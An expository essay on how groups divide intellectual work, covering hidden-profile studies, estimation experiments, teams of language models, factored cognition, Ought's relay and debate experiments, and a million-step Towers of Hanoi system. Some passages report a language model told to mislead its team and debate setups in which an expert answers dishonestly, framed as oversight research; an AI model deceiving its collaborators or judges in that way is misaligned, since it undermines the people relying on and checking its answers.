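A design project can employ a thousand people even if only a few should work on the core of the design. Thousands may work on a new airliner or computer chip, but most of them join after a much smaller group has settled the architecture. IBM's engineers built about nine different models of System/360 to a single architecture. For its operating system, OS/360, the ten architects had asked for ten months to write the specifications. That is about eight person-years, or roughly a sixth of 1 per cent of the 5,000 person-years that the system took.

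Some well-known machines came from groups that stayed small. Brooks mentions the isolated Lockheed team that produced the U-2 spy plane and the CDC 6600 computer, which Seymour Cray said he had developed with 35 people, "including the janitor". Brooks picked these cases because they succeeded, and he does not say how many small, isolated teams failed. He also concedes that hardly anyone could name a chief designer for the nuclear submarine Nautilus, which he credits to a skilled team.

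The architecture of a familiar product may be decades old. *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis* examines 100 components and their suppliers at three air conditioner manufacturers. Where the architecture was stable, the firms shared less information with suppliers of components that depended little on the rest of the product. Someone designing a fan for an ordinary air conditioner can work from a specification because earlier designers learned how the fan and the casing affect each other. Designers of a new kind of machine have to learn this as they work.

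A team's total work also includes any redesign afterwards. Brooks estimates that correcting mistakes often takes a third of the cost of a design, and perhaps 40 per cent of the effort. Lone designers make mistakes too, so dividing the work does not account for all of this. But if a hundred people worked through the extra year of debugging that he attributed to the OS/360 specifications, that year took 12 times as many person-hours as the ten architects had asked for.

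## Joining the parts and recognising the right answer

Teams often have to redo work because parts that looked sound separately do not fit together. A group can also go wrong when it already has everything it needs, because the member who knows a crucial fact may never mention it, or the others may give it too little weight.

### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose three people have to choose between two job candidates, Clark and Ruiz. Clark has four merits and Ruiz has six, all equally important. All three know Clark's four merits, and each also knows two of Ruiz's merits that the others don't. Each therefore sees four merits against two and prefers Clark, although anyone who knew all ten facts would choose Ruiz.

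Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985 in an experiment where students chose a student body president. *Process gains in group decision making* defines hidden profiles as tasks in which groups could outperform individuals. The three people here could do so, since none of them has enough information to choose correctly alone.

Stasser and Titus also proposed a model of why such groups fail. A fact has more chances to come up in discussion if more people know it. If each member has a 0.3 chance of mentioning any fact she knows, then by the one-solver formula, each of Clark's merits has a 66 per cent chance of coming up, but each of Ruiz's has only a 30 per cent chance.

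Each member does not know four of Ruiz's merits at first, and hears an average of 1.2 of them during the discussion. She then counts 3.2 merits for Ruiz and four for Clark, so she still prefers Clark. She would come to prefer Ruiz only if members mentioned more than half of the facts that they alone know.

In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years. Groups mentioned many more of the facts everyone knew than of those only one member knew, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were also eight times less likely to find the best option than groups without one, such as those in which everybody had all the facts. This measures how much a group loses when its information is scattered. The members would not necessarily have done better alone, because each started with facts that favoured the wrong option.

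Mentioning the facts is not always enough, because people judge new facts in light of what they already prefer. Someone who favours Clark may decide that a newly mentioned merit of Ruiz doesn't matter much. By one experimental estimate, almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile for this reason, even if they exchanged all the relevant information and coordinated perfectly.

Groups do better when they believe there is a right answer to find. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery. Some groups thought they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, while others thought they could only make a judgement. The groups that thought they could solve the case found the culprit more often when the crucial clues were scattered among their members. Believing that an answer can be shown to be right may give people a reason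 to keep looking for evidence after they have begun to agree.

Assigning someone to disagree can also help. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make it harder to carry out the decision. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the facts everyone knows point more strongly to the wrong option.

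Adding people doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In an experiment with online discussions of four to 32 people, those in medium-sized groups did best. Larger groups shared more facts but found it harder to clear up misunderstandings.

### Discussing a guess before averaging it

Sometimes no member knows the answer or a crucial fact, and the group has to combine several poor estimates into one. The usual advice is to collect the guesses independently and average them, because people who hear each other's guesses may copy the same mistake. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, found that a short discussion can produce a more accurate estimate than averaging independent guesses.

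Researchers tested 5,180 people in the audience at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. Each person had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower in metres. The audience then formed groups of five, and each group discussed four of the questions, with a minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

Averaging everyone's first guesses gave an error 52 per cent smaller than that of individual guesses. Averaging the agreed answers of just four groups gave an error 49 per cent smaller than that of the average first guess of the 1,400 people who made up the 280 groups with complete records.

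The discussions also took much less time in total. For each question, the 20 people in four groups each spent 20 seconds guessing and up to a minute talking, which adds up to about 27 minutes at most, while the 1,400 separate guesses took nearly eight person-hours. Most of those hours were probably wasted, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person.

Suppose people's guesses about a tower are 100 metres too low on average, with a standard deviation of 200 metres. The typical error of the average of *n* independent guesses is then

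√(100² + 200²/*n*)

The typical error is about 110 metres with 20 people and about 100 with 1,400. Adding more people could not bring it below 100, because they share the same bias. If discussion left groups' answers only 40 metres too low on average, with a standard deviation of 80, the average of four groups would have a typical error of about 57 metres.

Navajas and colleagues found that the agreed answers were less biased than the average first guesses within each group, though the statistical evidence was modest. They also found that discussion made members of the same group more alike but the groups more different from one another, so averaging across groups could cancel some of their errors. Five people's revised guesses, each from a different group, had a smaller average error than all the first guesses in the auditorium. Keeping the groups separate seems to have preserved some variety,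 as the breaks in communication did in Bernstein's route-finding experiment.

A second chance to think does not explain the improvement. When people answered questions twice without discussing them, the error of the average answer fell by less than 3 per cent. The researchers also tried seven simple rules for combining the first guesses within a group, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. The answers the groups agreed on were more accurate than those produced by any of these rules.

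However, a single group's answer was no better than the average of five people's independent guesses. The five members of each group also discussed the whole question instead of dividing the work, and nobody compared the groups with an expert on towers.

### Breaking an estimate into smaller ones

When the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 students in a laboratory, the students said they had used the minute mainly to share arguments and reason together. People may not remember accurately how they reached an answer, so some of the same researchers later recorded what group members wrote to each other.

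In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (2026), Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues had 125 groups of four discuss similar questions in online chatrooms. Some groups mostly traded their first guesses. Others broke the quantity they were estimating into simpler ones, estimated each roughly, and combined the results, a method named after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

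One group estimated the number of steps inside the Obelisk in Buenos Aires by reasoning that it was about 70 metres tall, like a building with 20 floors. One member suggested ten steps per floor, or 200 in total, and another thought 15 was more likely, which would make 300. They settled on 250, but the correct answer is 206. Another group that mostly traded guesses also settled on 250. The first group's original suggestion was nearly right and the correction made it worse, so breaking up a problem does not guarantee a better answer.

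Splitting an estimate into parts helps when people know more about the parts than about the whole. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 3, while guesses for the number of floors and the steps per floor are each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the two errors are independent, they sometimes cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8. But each extra part adds its own error. If people multiplied eight such estimates, the result would typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.1, slightly worse than guessing directly.

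In the chatrooms, groups that relied more on breaking up the question had smaller errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), accounting for only about 4 per cent of the variation in error. Groups that reasoned this way might also have differed in other respects, so the researchers ran an experiment with 60 new groups. Using video instructions, they told half the groups to split the question into smaller estimates and the other half to share and combine their first guesses.

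The groups that split the question were more accurate, though the difference was small and only just statistically significant. Their answers beat 73 per cent of their members' own first guesses, compared with 63 per cent in the other groups. This is better evidence than the correlation because the groups were randomly assigned their instructions.

In a third experiment, 20 groups and 80 people working alone received the instruction to split a question into parts. Both groups and individuals improved on their first guesses, but people in groups improved more. They were also more likely to write that a number was too high or too low, or that another would be better. People whose discussions contained more of these remarks made smaller errors afterwards. Breaking a question into parts may help a group by giving its members specific assumptions to check.

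The study compared one person who had heard three colleagues' ideas with one who had heard none. To keep person-hours equal, it would be fairer to compare each group with the average estimate of four people who had each used the method alone. The study also tested only numerical estimates, and the researchers note that many group decisions involve plans or explanations, which can't be averaged.

These groups split the problem into parts but did not divide the parts among their members. They discussed the floors and the steps together, so the member who questioned the number of steps had also heard the reasoning about the floors. If separate people had supplied the two numbers, a third person could have multiplied them quickly, but perhaps nobody would have asked whether both were reasonable.

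### When one member is the expert

A group with an expert has less reason to average its members' answers if the others recognise her and accept her judgement. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of language models, the AI programs behind chatbots, could recognise and defer to an expert member.

In one task, four models ranked 15 items by how useful each would be for survival after a crash landing on the moon. The researchers gave one model the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. The models stated their opinions, discussed them for four rounds and voted. Their score was the total number of places by which their ranking differed from NASA's, so lower was better.

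The teams scored about 25, worse than the expert model's score of about 15 alone. Telling a team which model was the expert, and instructing the others not to compromise, made no real difference. When all four models had NASA's reasoning, they scored about 16 together, so discussion by itself did little harm. The teams did badly because the non-experts did not adopt what the expert knew.

The transcripts suggest why. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater was not very useful because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon in temperature-controlled suits. Another model called these points valid, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. On the moon task, teams did worse when non-experts proposed more compromises and when the expert gave way more often. The same pattern appeared in a hidden-profile task, but was not statistically significant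 in a third task, about survival at sea.

In the hidden-profile task, the models ranked four candidates for student body president. When each model had private information about one candidate, teams made an average error of 5.0, compared with 2.6 for a single model that had all the information. Telling the teams which model had information about each candidate reduced the error to 3.8, though they still lost some of the information. Knowing who knew what also seemed to help the radio-builders who had trained together.

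Pappu and colleagues report losses of up to 41.1 per cent on a different set of tests, which are standard examinations for AI models. That figure compares the team with a nominal group of the same four models. Comparing the team with its best single model gives a different impression:

| Test (100 questions each) | Best single model | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | At least one model right |
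|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the teams scored 28 per cent and the expert 47.5 per cent, which is the relative loss of 41.1 per cent. These teams did not know which member was the expert, although the paper's summary suggests they did. For teams that did know, the loss was about 24 per cent. Teams that were not told nearly matched their best model on four of the five tests but did much worse on the fifth, mathematics.

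Teams that knew which member was the expert beat the best single model on four tests. With only 100 questions per test, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The researchers also chose the expert for each question based on which models had answered it correctly, giving the teams help they would not have in practice.

Human groups that do not know who their expert is also usually beat their average member but not their best one. Pappu and colleagues contrast the models with people in earlier experiments, who matched their expert once they knew who it was. But Pappu and colleagues did not test people themselves, and their survival and candidate tasks used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Newer models might defer more readily. The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them compromise, but they did not test this.

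### When compromise helps

Compromise did more harm on the moon than in the Buenos Aires auditorium because the members' errors were probably different in kind. Suppose an expert's typical error is *e*, each of the other *n* − 1 members has a typical error of *d*, and all these errors are independent and unbiased. The average of everyone's answers then has a typical error of

√(*e*² + (*n* − 1)*d*²) / *n*

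This is smaller than the expert's error as long as *d* is less than *e*√(*n* + 1). In a team of four, averaging beats deferring to the expert unless the others' errors are more than about 2.2 times as large as hers. Adding non-experts makes averaging safer, because their errors cancel.

If the non-experts all make the same mistake, averaging the team's answers doesn't cancel it out. Suppose the expert ranks the heater 13th and everyone else ranks it 5th because they think the moon is cold. The average is 9th for a team of two, 7th for a team of four, and 6th for a team of eight. The models' results followed this pattern, with teams falling further behind their expert as they grew from two members to eight.

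The same arithmetic may explain why the teams were hard to sabotage. When the researchers gave one model the worst possible ranking and told it to mislead the others, the team's score hardly fell. Giving every member equal weight limits the harm one bad member can do, but also how much one expert can help.

### Whether shared aims are enough

The teams of language models wasted much of their experts' knowledge, even though the models have no careers to protect. This bears on the dispute between Wei Dai and John Wentworth about why organisations work badly and whether a group of identical, well-meaning workers would do better.

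Dai doubted that real firms are a good guide because, he said, economists' explanations of why firms exist and where markets go wrong all assume that people have different interests. Without that assumption, it would be hard to explain even why people work in large hierarchical firms instead of selling their services to each other as independent contractors.

Wentworth had studied the same theories but concluded that a major limit on firms was credit assignment, or working out whose contribution caused a success or a failure. He argued that this is at least as much a problem of information as of incentives, which is how economists usually treat it. Suppose five people each supply a part that works nine times out of ten. If the product needs all five parts, it will work only 59 per cent of the time. When it fails, the five cannot tell from the failure alone whose part was at fault, even if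 they are all honest and want the same thing.

Dai accepted that credit might be hard to assign even without selfishness. But everyone in a real company has a reason to claim too much credit, so he asked how Wentworth could know from those companies what would happen if people weren't selfish. Wentworth pointed to the start-ups where he had worked, because their staff mostly shared the same aims.

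Ben Pace, who worked on the Lightcone team, supported Wentworth with two examples of people who trusted each other but still used prices. Early in the Covid pandemic, he and his housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and meeting friends. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. At that price, an infection would cost a million dollars, their estimate of the harm it would do to the whole house. Someone considering a visit that carried 20 microcovids only had to decide whether it was worth 20 dollars to her.

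At Lightcone, when someone asked a colleague to stay late for a meeting or move desks, the colleague might name a price. Sometimes the price was much higher than the person asking had expected, because the request caused an inconvenience he had not known about. Pace thought the colleagues wanted the same things and used prices mainly because neither knew how much the request mattered to the other.

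Dai did not dispute that prices carry information, but replied that conflicting interests make them less accurate. Suppose staying late for a meeting would cost a colleague 30 dollars and be worth 40 to the person who wants the meeting. If the colleague asks for 45, hoping to profit, the meeting does not happen, although both would have gained at 35. Dai also argued that working out such costs might not matter much in the AI proposal they were discussing, which in theory has unlimited free labour.

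Pace's examples show that people with broadly shared aims can still find prices useful. The examples do not cleanly separate information from incentives, because the housemates wanted different outings and the charge made them pay for the risk they imposed on others. Prices are also better suited to deciding whether someone should stay late than to joining partial solutions, because the price a colleague puts on an hour of her time does not show whether her argument is correct.

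Dai showed that the failures of companies are weak evidence about workers who all want the same thing. He did not show that such workers would succeed, and he said he was sceptical of the AI proposal. Wentworth gave good reasons to expect some difficulties to remain, but his evidence about their size came from his own experience. The hidden-profile experiments are stronger evidence for his view, because students can fail to combine their information even when they have little to gain by hiding it. Even if labour were free, adding more workers would not necessarily help, since larger teams of models made less use of their expert.

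### How persuasive errors spread

Wentworth also argued that well-meaning workers can pass on persuasive mistakes. Suppose many people answer small questions and others combine their answers, level by level, until one person at the top receives a result. Someone near the bottom might ignore her question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If her argument is convincing but wrong, the people above her may pass it on in good faith. A large enough group will produce many such arguments, and the most persuasive ones will be passed up through the most levels.

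In an invented example, 1,024 people at the bottom send their answers up through ten levels, and each person above them combines two reports. If one answer in a thousand is a persuasive mistake and nobody catches these mistakes, the chance that at least one reaches the top is 64 per cent. If each person who receives such a mistake has an independent, even chance of catching it, that chance falls to about one in a thousand.

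Copies of the same person would lose much of this protection. They would have fewer conflicts of interest, but if one accepted a bad argument, the others probably would too. If every copy misses the same half of these mistakes and catches the rest, the chance that one reaches the top is about 40 per cent, no matter how many levels check it.

Wentworth did not estimate how often such mistakes would occur in practice. The sabotage experiment gives some reason to doubt that one misleading member can easily take over a group, but its teams were small, and nobody had selected the saboteur's arguments from thousands for their persuasiveness. When another participant asked about frequent experiments, Wentworth said they would make him much more optimistic. He also doubted that persuasive errors would cripple a society of copies of himself, because the copies would be watching for such errors. He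 did not fully trust this judgement, since most people probably think copies of themselves would avoid the usual mistakes.

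## Contributors who never see the whole problem

Wentworth's worry about persuasive errors concerned what AI safety researchers call factored cognition, in which people solve a hard problem by answering many small, self-contained questions. They do not see the whole problem or know what their answers are for. Few firms would choose to divide their work so finely.

### A tree of people with one question each

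Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran experiments on the idea from 2018. Its paper *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose a woman has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. She can look up facts and do calculations, but she doesn't have time to learn a branch of physics she has never heard of. Now suppose she can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that she sees their answers at once. If each copy can call on 100 more copies, she can get more than 2,500 hours of work from 10,100 assistants within her 15 minutes.

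In 2016 Christiano described a version of this process that never stops and named it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person named Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult further copies, and so on.

Suppose Hugh is asked whether a town should build a bridge. He asks one copy how many people would use it and another what it would cost. The copy working on the cost asks how much steel the bridge needs and what a tonne of steel costs. The copy who looks up the price of steel never learns that anyone is planning a bridge. This does no harm if any steel will do. But if the bridge needs a grade that resists salt water, whoever asks for the price has to include that detail, so they must already know which details affect the answer.

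Nobody could hire enough people to fill such a tree. If each person asks two questions and the tree has 100 levels below Hugh, the bottom level alone has 2¹⁰⁰ people, or about 10³⁰. Christiano intended HCH as a standard for machines to approximate. He considered it his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, though he said it had plenty of problems.

The idea also suggests a way to train AI. A program that learns by imitation needs many examples of what people do, and researchers can record thousands of people thinking for ten minutes but not for ten years. Ought hoped to break deliberation into tasks short enough to record, train a program to imitate them, and apply that program repeatedly to harder questions. This is a central part of Christiano's proposal to combine weak agents, train a new agent to imitate the combination, and repeat.

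Christiano did not claim to know that this would work. A machine version of HCH could be at most as capable as the program that predicts Hugh's answers, and he said he didn't know whether it would reach that level. He also saw a conflict between ability and safety. A more guarded Hugh would achieve less, but the system would be more likely to reflect what Hugh wants.

### How this differs from a team

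Members of an ordinary team know what they are working towards. Someone who designs the battery of an electric car may know little about its brakes, but she knows she is helping to build a car. In factored cognition, each task has to be self-contained, so that someone can do it without knowing what it is for. A person working on part of a physics problem might not even know that it has anything to do with physics.

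An engineer in the 2022 exchange about decomposition explained what a team might lose when its members don't see the whole problem. He agreed that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any of them could alone. But in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until each understands much of what the others are doing. The best solution to a laser problem is sometimes to change an algorithm, and the best solution to a chip problem is sometimes to realise that the users need something slightly different. He expected a project to collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten. The parts of his devices interacted strongly, so his experience may not apply to jobs whose parts interact less.

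The magma project in algebra came closer to factored cognition, but its contributors knew the goal, and the organisers had written the tasks for them. In factored cognition, the workers also have to divide up the problem.

HCH also lacks specialists, because every contributor is a copy of Hugh and none has spent years studying steel or traffic. The tree can still outperform Hugh alone because it puts far more hours into the problem, but with equal person-hours it would have no specialists to make up for the losses from communication. That may not matter to Christiano's plan if copies of a program are cheap to run.

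### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment for Ought in which programmers worked in relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles require both mathematical insight and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

The first player read the problem, then started taking notes in a shared document and writing code in an editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when someone found an answer that the website accepted.

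In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

Ought's researchers estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. Players solved one of the problems, Prize Strings, in three turns, or at most 30 minutes, which is within the range for one person. In the longest relay, 41 players worked on a problem about a special kind of number for up to 410 minutes, more than four times the longest solo estimate, and never solved it. They made substantial progress, but one line of their program still recorded the first digit of a number wrongly when the last player stopped. Each player had only ten minutes, which was too short to learn what the program did and then find the mistake.

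The totals probably make the relay look worse than it was. The players spent 48 hours and solved four problems, an average of 12 hours per solution, but most of that time went into problems that nobody finished. Ought reports that only 25 of the 40 problems had at least five turns. The other 15 had at most 40 minutes of work, which might not have been enough for one person either. On another unsolved problem, the players' answer was wrong by only 0.00000001.

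One player later recalled taking over ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The player made the most progress when someone had left a small job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Short turns can make a problem impossible to solve. Suppose a problem needs 60 minutes of useful work, and every player spends four minutes reading the problem, plus half a minute on the notes from each earlier turn. With ten-minute turns, the first player does six minutes of useful work, the next does five and a half, and the thirteenth does none. The group stops after 39 minutes of progress, no matter how many more people join. With 30-minute turns, the third player finishes the problem after about 74 minutes in total. Ten-minute turns could also work if some players spent theirs shortening the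 notes, as a few did in the real relay.

Shah had guessed beforehand that one of the harder problems would take the relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him, or over 250 person-hours. He later said he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. On easier problems, he thought the fifth player might ignore the notes and work out the answer. A participant told Wentworth that this did happen, and that the same person usually did it. But on Prize Strings the players built on each other's work.

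Goldhaber and his colleagues did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and they concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone. Some players could not have solved the problems even with unlimited time, so a failure did not necessarily come from dividing the work. Most players were strangers and could not be sure that earlier code was correct. They also needed several turns to learn to prepare the problem for the next person instead of making as much progress as possible themselves. Experienced teams might have done better, but Ought decided not to continue with the relay.

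### Questions arranged in a tree

Players in the relay could read the original problem. Later in 2018, Ought tried an arrangement closer to HCH. Its Mosaic software showed one question at a time to each participant, who could answer it or pass subquestions to others. Ought held seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each. In six of them, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They generally had 90 seconds for each contribution.

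One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes. Ought found that dividing it this way took at least one to two hours, so participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. The divided method took at least six times as much work if these are person-hours, and far more if they are elapsed hours.

Reading questions are a harsh test of dividing the work, because one person can answer them in ten minutes without help, and even a little explaining can take more work than the whole job. Ought was using them to learn how to run such experiments before trying longer problems. It thought participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hardest part of the idea.

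The sessions led Ought to change the method. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought became more interested in limiting how much they could read and write, perhaps to 400 characters of each. It also let some participants, called oracles, see all the background and answer any subquestion that others could clearly have divided. This saved time for the difficult parts, but someone had to judge correctly which parts were easy.

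Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that interesting tasks still needed extremely large trees, so from March 2019 participants chose between answers instead of producing them. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a completed sudoku, and if experts can already produce good answers, a group only needs to recognise them.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read the review gave different answers, one honestly and the other to mislead the judge. The judge could ask them up to six further questions. The experts again gave two answers to each question, and a new judge chose between them in the same way.

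These trees also grew large. If every judge asks six questions, a tree with four levels below the first judge needs 1,555 judges. In one real tree, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a decision on the original question. Ought then had the two experts agree on one branch to explore and accept each other's answers on the rest. This reduces the number of judges in the four-level example to five.

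By October 2019, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably find the honest answer. It had hoped that participants who played repeatedly would discover good ways to question the experts, but many of the methods they found worked only for album reviews. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with some knowledge of probability and logic, needed to spend concentrated time designing better methods. Dividing a problem among people with little time may therefore depend on someone first thinking at length about how to divide it.

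### Checking an argument one step at a time

In its next experiment, Ought (2020) had its employees prepare the whole argument in advance. An employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that she considered clearly true or clearly false. She supported the claim with smaller claims and supported those with quotations. Another employee added quotations that cast doubt on the argument. Each judge then saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely its claim was to be true. An argument passed only if the judges accepted every step.

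The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than chance. With the full arguments, they accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones, so they were right about 34 of the 49, or 69 per cent. A judge who rejected every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time.

This is modest evidence that people can judge an argument without seeing all of it. Ought chose the scoring rule after seeing the results, and two other rules gave 59 and 55 per cent. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Arguments with smaller claims were not clearly better than arguments that supported the main claim directly with quotations, although added levels are meant to let people handle harder questions. The employees who built the arguments had read the whole review, so only the judging was divided.

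Some mistakes came from the missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations described them as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, since one had graduated from college. But the evidence was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a 200-character quotation. More judges would not have helped if they had all seen the same misleading quotations.

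### Inventing a method that needs calculus

Ought tested tasks that one person could do alone, but Yudkowsky's objection concerned ideas that no worker in the tree would have time to learn. In the 2018 exchange published by MIRI, he imagined workers who know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop working after that day. He asked how a group of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks, which are the programs behind most modern AI.

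The method uses second derivatives, which measure how quickly a rate of change is changing. A teacher can explain them by comparing them to acceleration. But Yudkowsky knew of no comparison that would let someone use the whole method in a design without understanding the math of calculus, and he doubted that someone who didn't know calculus would invent one.

Passing on notes might not help. If calculus takes 100 hours to learn and each worker has eight, nobody can finish learning it, however good the notes are. The burden of knowledge that Jones found among inventors would be much heavier in a group whose members each worked for only one day.

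Workers can sometimes apply a rule without understanding it. For example, someone who knows only algebra can find the derivative of *x*³ by multiplying by the power and then reducing the power by one, which gives 3*x*². Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, showed how much rules can do using a question-answering system that recorded a person's steps and reused them. After he worked through two small examples in the lambda calculus, a simple language that can express any computation, the system could evaluate every other expression by itself. So answering small questions is in principle enough to carry out any program, if somebody supplies the program.

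That does not answer Yudkowsky, who had already accepted that the workers could run a program they did not understand. He compared them to a dog trained to operate a computer, and to the man in the philosopher John Searle's story of the Chinese room. The man knows no Chinese, but he follows rules for arranging Chinese characters, and people outside receive sensible replies. Yudkowsky pointed out that such a man could not use the conversation to order the food he likes. Similarly, well-meaning workers cannot make sure that a method serves good ends if they do not understand what it does. The tree might then succeed at the task, but the workers' good intentions would no longer be a reason to trust it.

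Christiano agreed that the system would be unsafe if its workers unknowingly ran a program with harmful aims. But he thought even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers to their questions. He wanted to settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky about decomposition by experiment. He didn't want to use Hessian-free optimisation as the test, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought researchers could test tasks that seemed even harder to him, but he wasn't sure which ones Yudkowsky would consider harder.

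A fair test with people would use a problem that nobody in the group has time to learn how to solve, such as the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. One researcher who followed Ought's work did not expect a small number of people to succeed at this without extra tricks, but he thought factored cognition might still work with much larger trees, perhaps partly automated. If so, Christiano's appeal to experiment is weaker, because a failure with people would be little evidence about whether his plan would work with machines.

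### One problem that nobody can divide

Wentworth points out that a single indivisible subproblem could make Christiano's plan fail, and this becomes more likely the more subproblems the plan contains. Suppose a plan depends on solving 1,000 subproblems, and people have the same independent chance of solving each one. If that chance is 99 per cent, the whole plan has less than one chance in 20,000 of succeeding. At 99.9 per cent, it has a 37 per cent chance, and at 99.99 per cent, a 90 per cent chance.

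A problem that can't be divided is not an obstacle if one worker can solve it in the time she has. Wentworth's argument is therefore much stronger against plans that give each worker ten minutes than against plans that give each worker a month. There might also be a way to reach the plan's goal without solving a difficult subproblem, in which case failing to divide that subproblem would not be fatal.

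Another participant in the 2022 exchange complained that people could go on forever finding examples for and against decomposition. Wentworth replied that an endless supply of problems people are bad at dividing would make the plan fail, because it has to divide the large majority of problems. This is a good argument against a method meant to work on everything, but it is less convincing about AI safety in particular, because his examples were mostly from business, such as contracts and mortgages. He was much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world, and the magma project supports his optimism about mathematics.

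Shah argued that copies of an AI would have advantages over a company besides having fewer conflicts of interest. Designers would need to develop a good working procedure only once, because every worker is the same program. If training takes 100 hours per worker, a company needs a million person-hours to train 10,000 employees, while the AI's designers can train one worker and copy it. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if so much depended on it, it should be central to the proposals and someone should test it with people now.

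Shah also pointed out that the tree could become vastly larger than any human organisation and might use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth found this less persuasive because organisations seem to work worse as they grow, and he wanted a reason to think that this would reverse at enormous sizes.

Another reply is that the workers would become more capable over time. In Christiano's plan, each new agent learns to imitate a group of earlier ones, so a later worker might solve a problem that the first workers could neither solve nor divide. The first group then only has to do somewhat better than each member would alone. If it does no better, imitating it gains nothing. Ought's experiments had not shown that groups have this advantage on short tasks.

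### A million moves without a mistake

Language models let researchers test decomposition with thousands of workers that have no memory of earlier tasks. By September 2022, Ought had published software for writing programs that combine many small tasks for these models. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used separate agents for each step of a very long puzzle.

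The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to almost nothing. A model that gets one move in 100 wrong will usually fail long before it reaches a thousand moves.

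Each agent in Meyerson's system chose one move and described the resulting position for the next agent. Several agents worked on each move independently, and the system accepted an answer once it had *k* more votes than any other. The system discarded badly formatted answers, because an agent that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too.

If each agent is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong agents choose the same wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote with probability

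*p*^*k* / [*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*]

With *p* = 0.99, a small increase in the required lead makes a very large difference over a million moves:

| Lead required | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Average number of wrong moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Almost none |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | Almost none |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

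With a lead of four, the system needs only about four votes per move, so it does about four times the work it would without voting. Meyerson and colleagues completed more than a million moves without an error, and relatively small models were good enough.

This relay worked, and much of the difference from Ought's comes from the puzzle. The positions of 20 disks fit into a short note that never gets longer, and the next agent doesn't need to know how the disks got there. The programmers in 2018 inherited a partly finished argument, a growing document and code that might contain mistakes. They also had to decide on the next step, while Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps beforehand.

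As in groups of people, voting makes the result worse when most of the voters make the same mistake. If 40 per cent of agents get a step right and the others all choose the same wrong move, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the chance of accepting the right move from 40 per cent to about 16 per cent.

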